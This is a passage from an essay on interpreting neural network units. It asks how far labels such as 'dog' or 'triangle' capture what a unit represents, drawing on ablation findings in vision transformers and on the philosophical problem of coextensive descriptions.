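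All these figures concern what makes a unit respond. Oikarinen and colleagues left the unit's effects on the network's answers for future work, and a label that predicts when a unit responds may not predict those effects. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looked at vision transformers, a common type of image network. In their later stages, the most active features tended to work against the network's choice of category, and other features drove it. When the researchers removed the patterns of activity most closely associated with a category, the network's performance fell more on other categories than on that one. Someone who had labelled such a pattern "dog" would have expected the opposite. The label might still be right, since the network could use a signal about dogs for something besides promoting the answer "dog", but we couldn't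 learn that use from the label.

### Three sides and three angles

Nobody can test every picture, even on a network. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 10-by-10-pixel pictures in which each pixel is black or white, and showing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. However many pictures an experimenter has tried, some descriptions will agree on all of them and differ on others. For example, "dog" and "dog, or one particular pattern of static" agree until somebody tests that pattern. Until then, it is sensible to prefer "dog" because it is simpler, but the results don't rule out the other description. The same problem arises with currents, tasks and combinations, because experimenters don't have time to try them all on a monkey.

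If two descriptions apply to different things in some possible case, a test of that case could in principle separate them. But some descriptions apply to the same things in every possible case. A flat, closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. So if a unit responds to all triangles and nothing else, "three-sided" and "three-angled" will get the same overlap score on any set of pictures. They will also apply on the same occasions when the experimenter switches the unit off, changes the task or combines its signal with another.

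If only satisfaction conditions matter, both descriptions are exactly right. By a Fregean standard they differ in meaning, since a child can count a figure's sides without thinking about its angles. An experimenter might try to choose between them by testing the unit with figures that aren't quite triangles. If the unit responds to three corners with gaps between them, but not to three sides with the corners missing, it probably detects triangles by their corners. But Millikan, for one, wouldn't accept that how the unit recognises triangles settles what it represents.

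An animal's later choices might be a better clue. Suppose it learns to pick out triangles with equal sides, which are also the triangles with equal angles. The experimenter then offers it a rhombus, which has equal sides but unequal angles, and an oblong, which has equal angles but unequal sides. If it picks the rhombus, it has probably been comparing sides. This conclusion assumes that the animal was doing the same thing with the triangles. Even then, no figure could rule out some other descriptions, such as "equal-sided, and not both red and not red". It would be silly to attribute this longer description to the animal, because it has no apparent need for the extra words, but its responses would be the same under either description.
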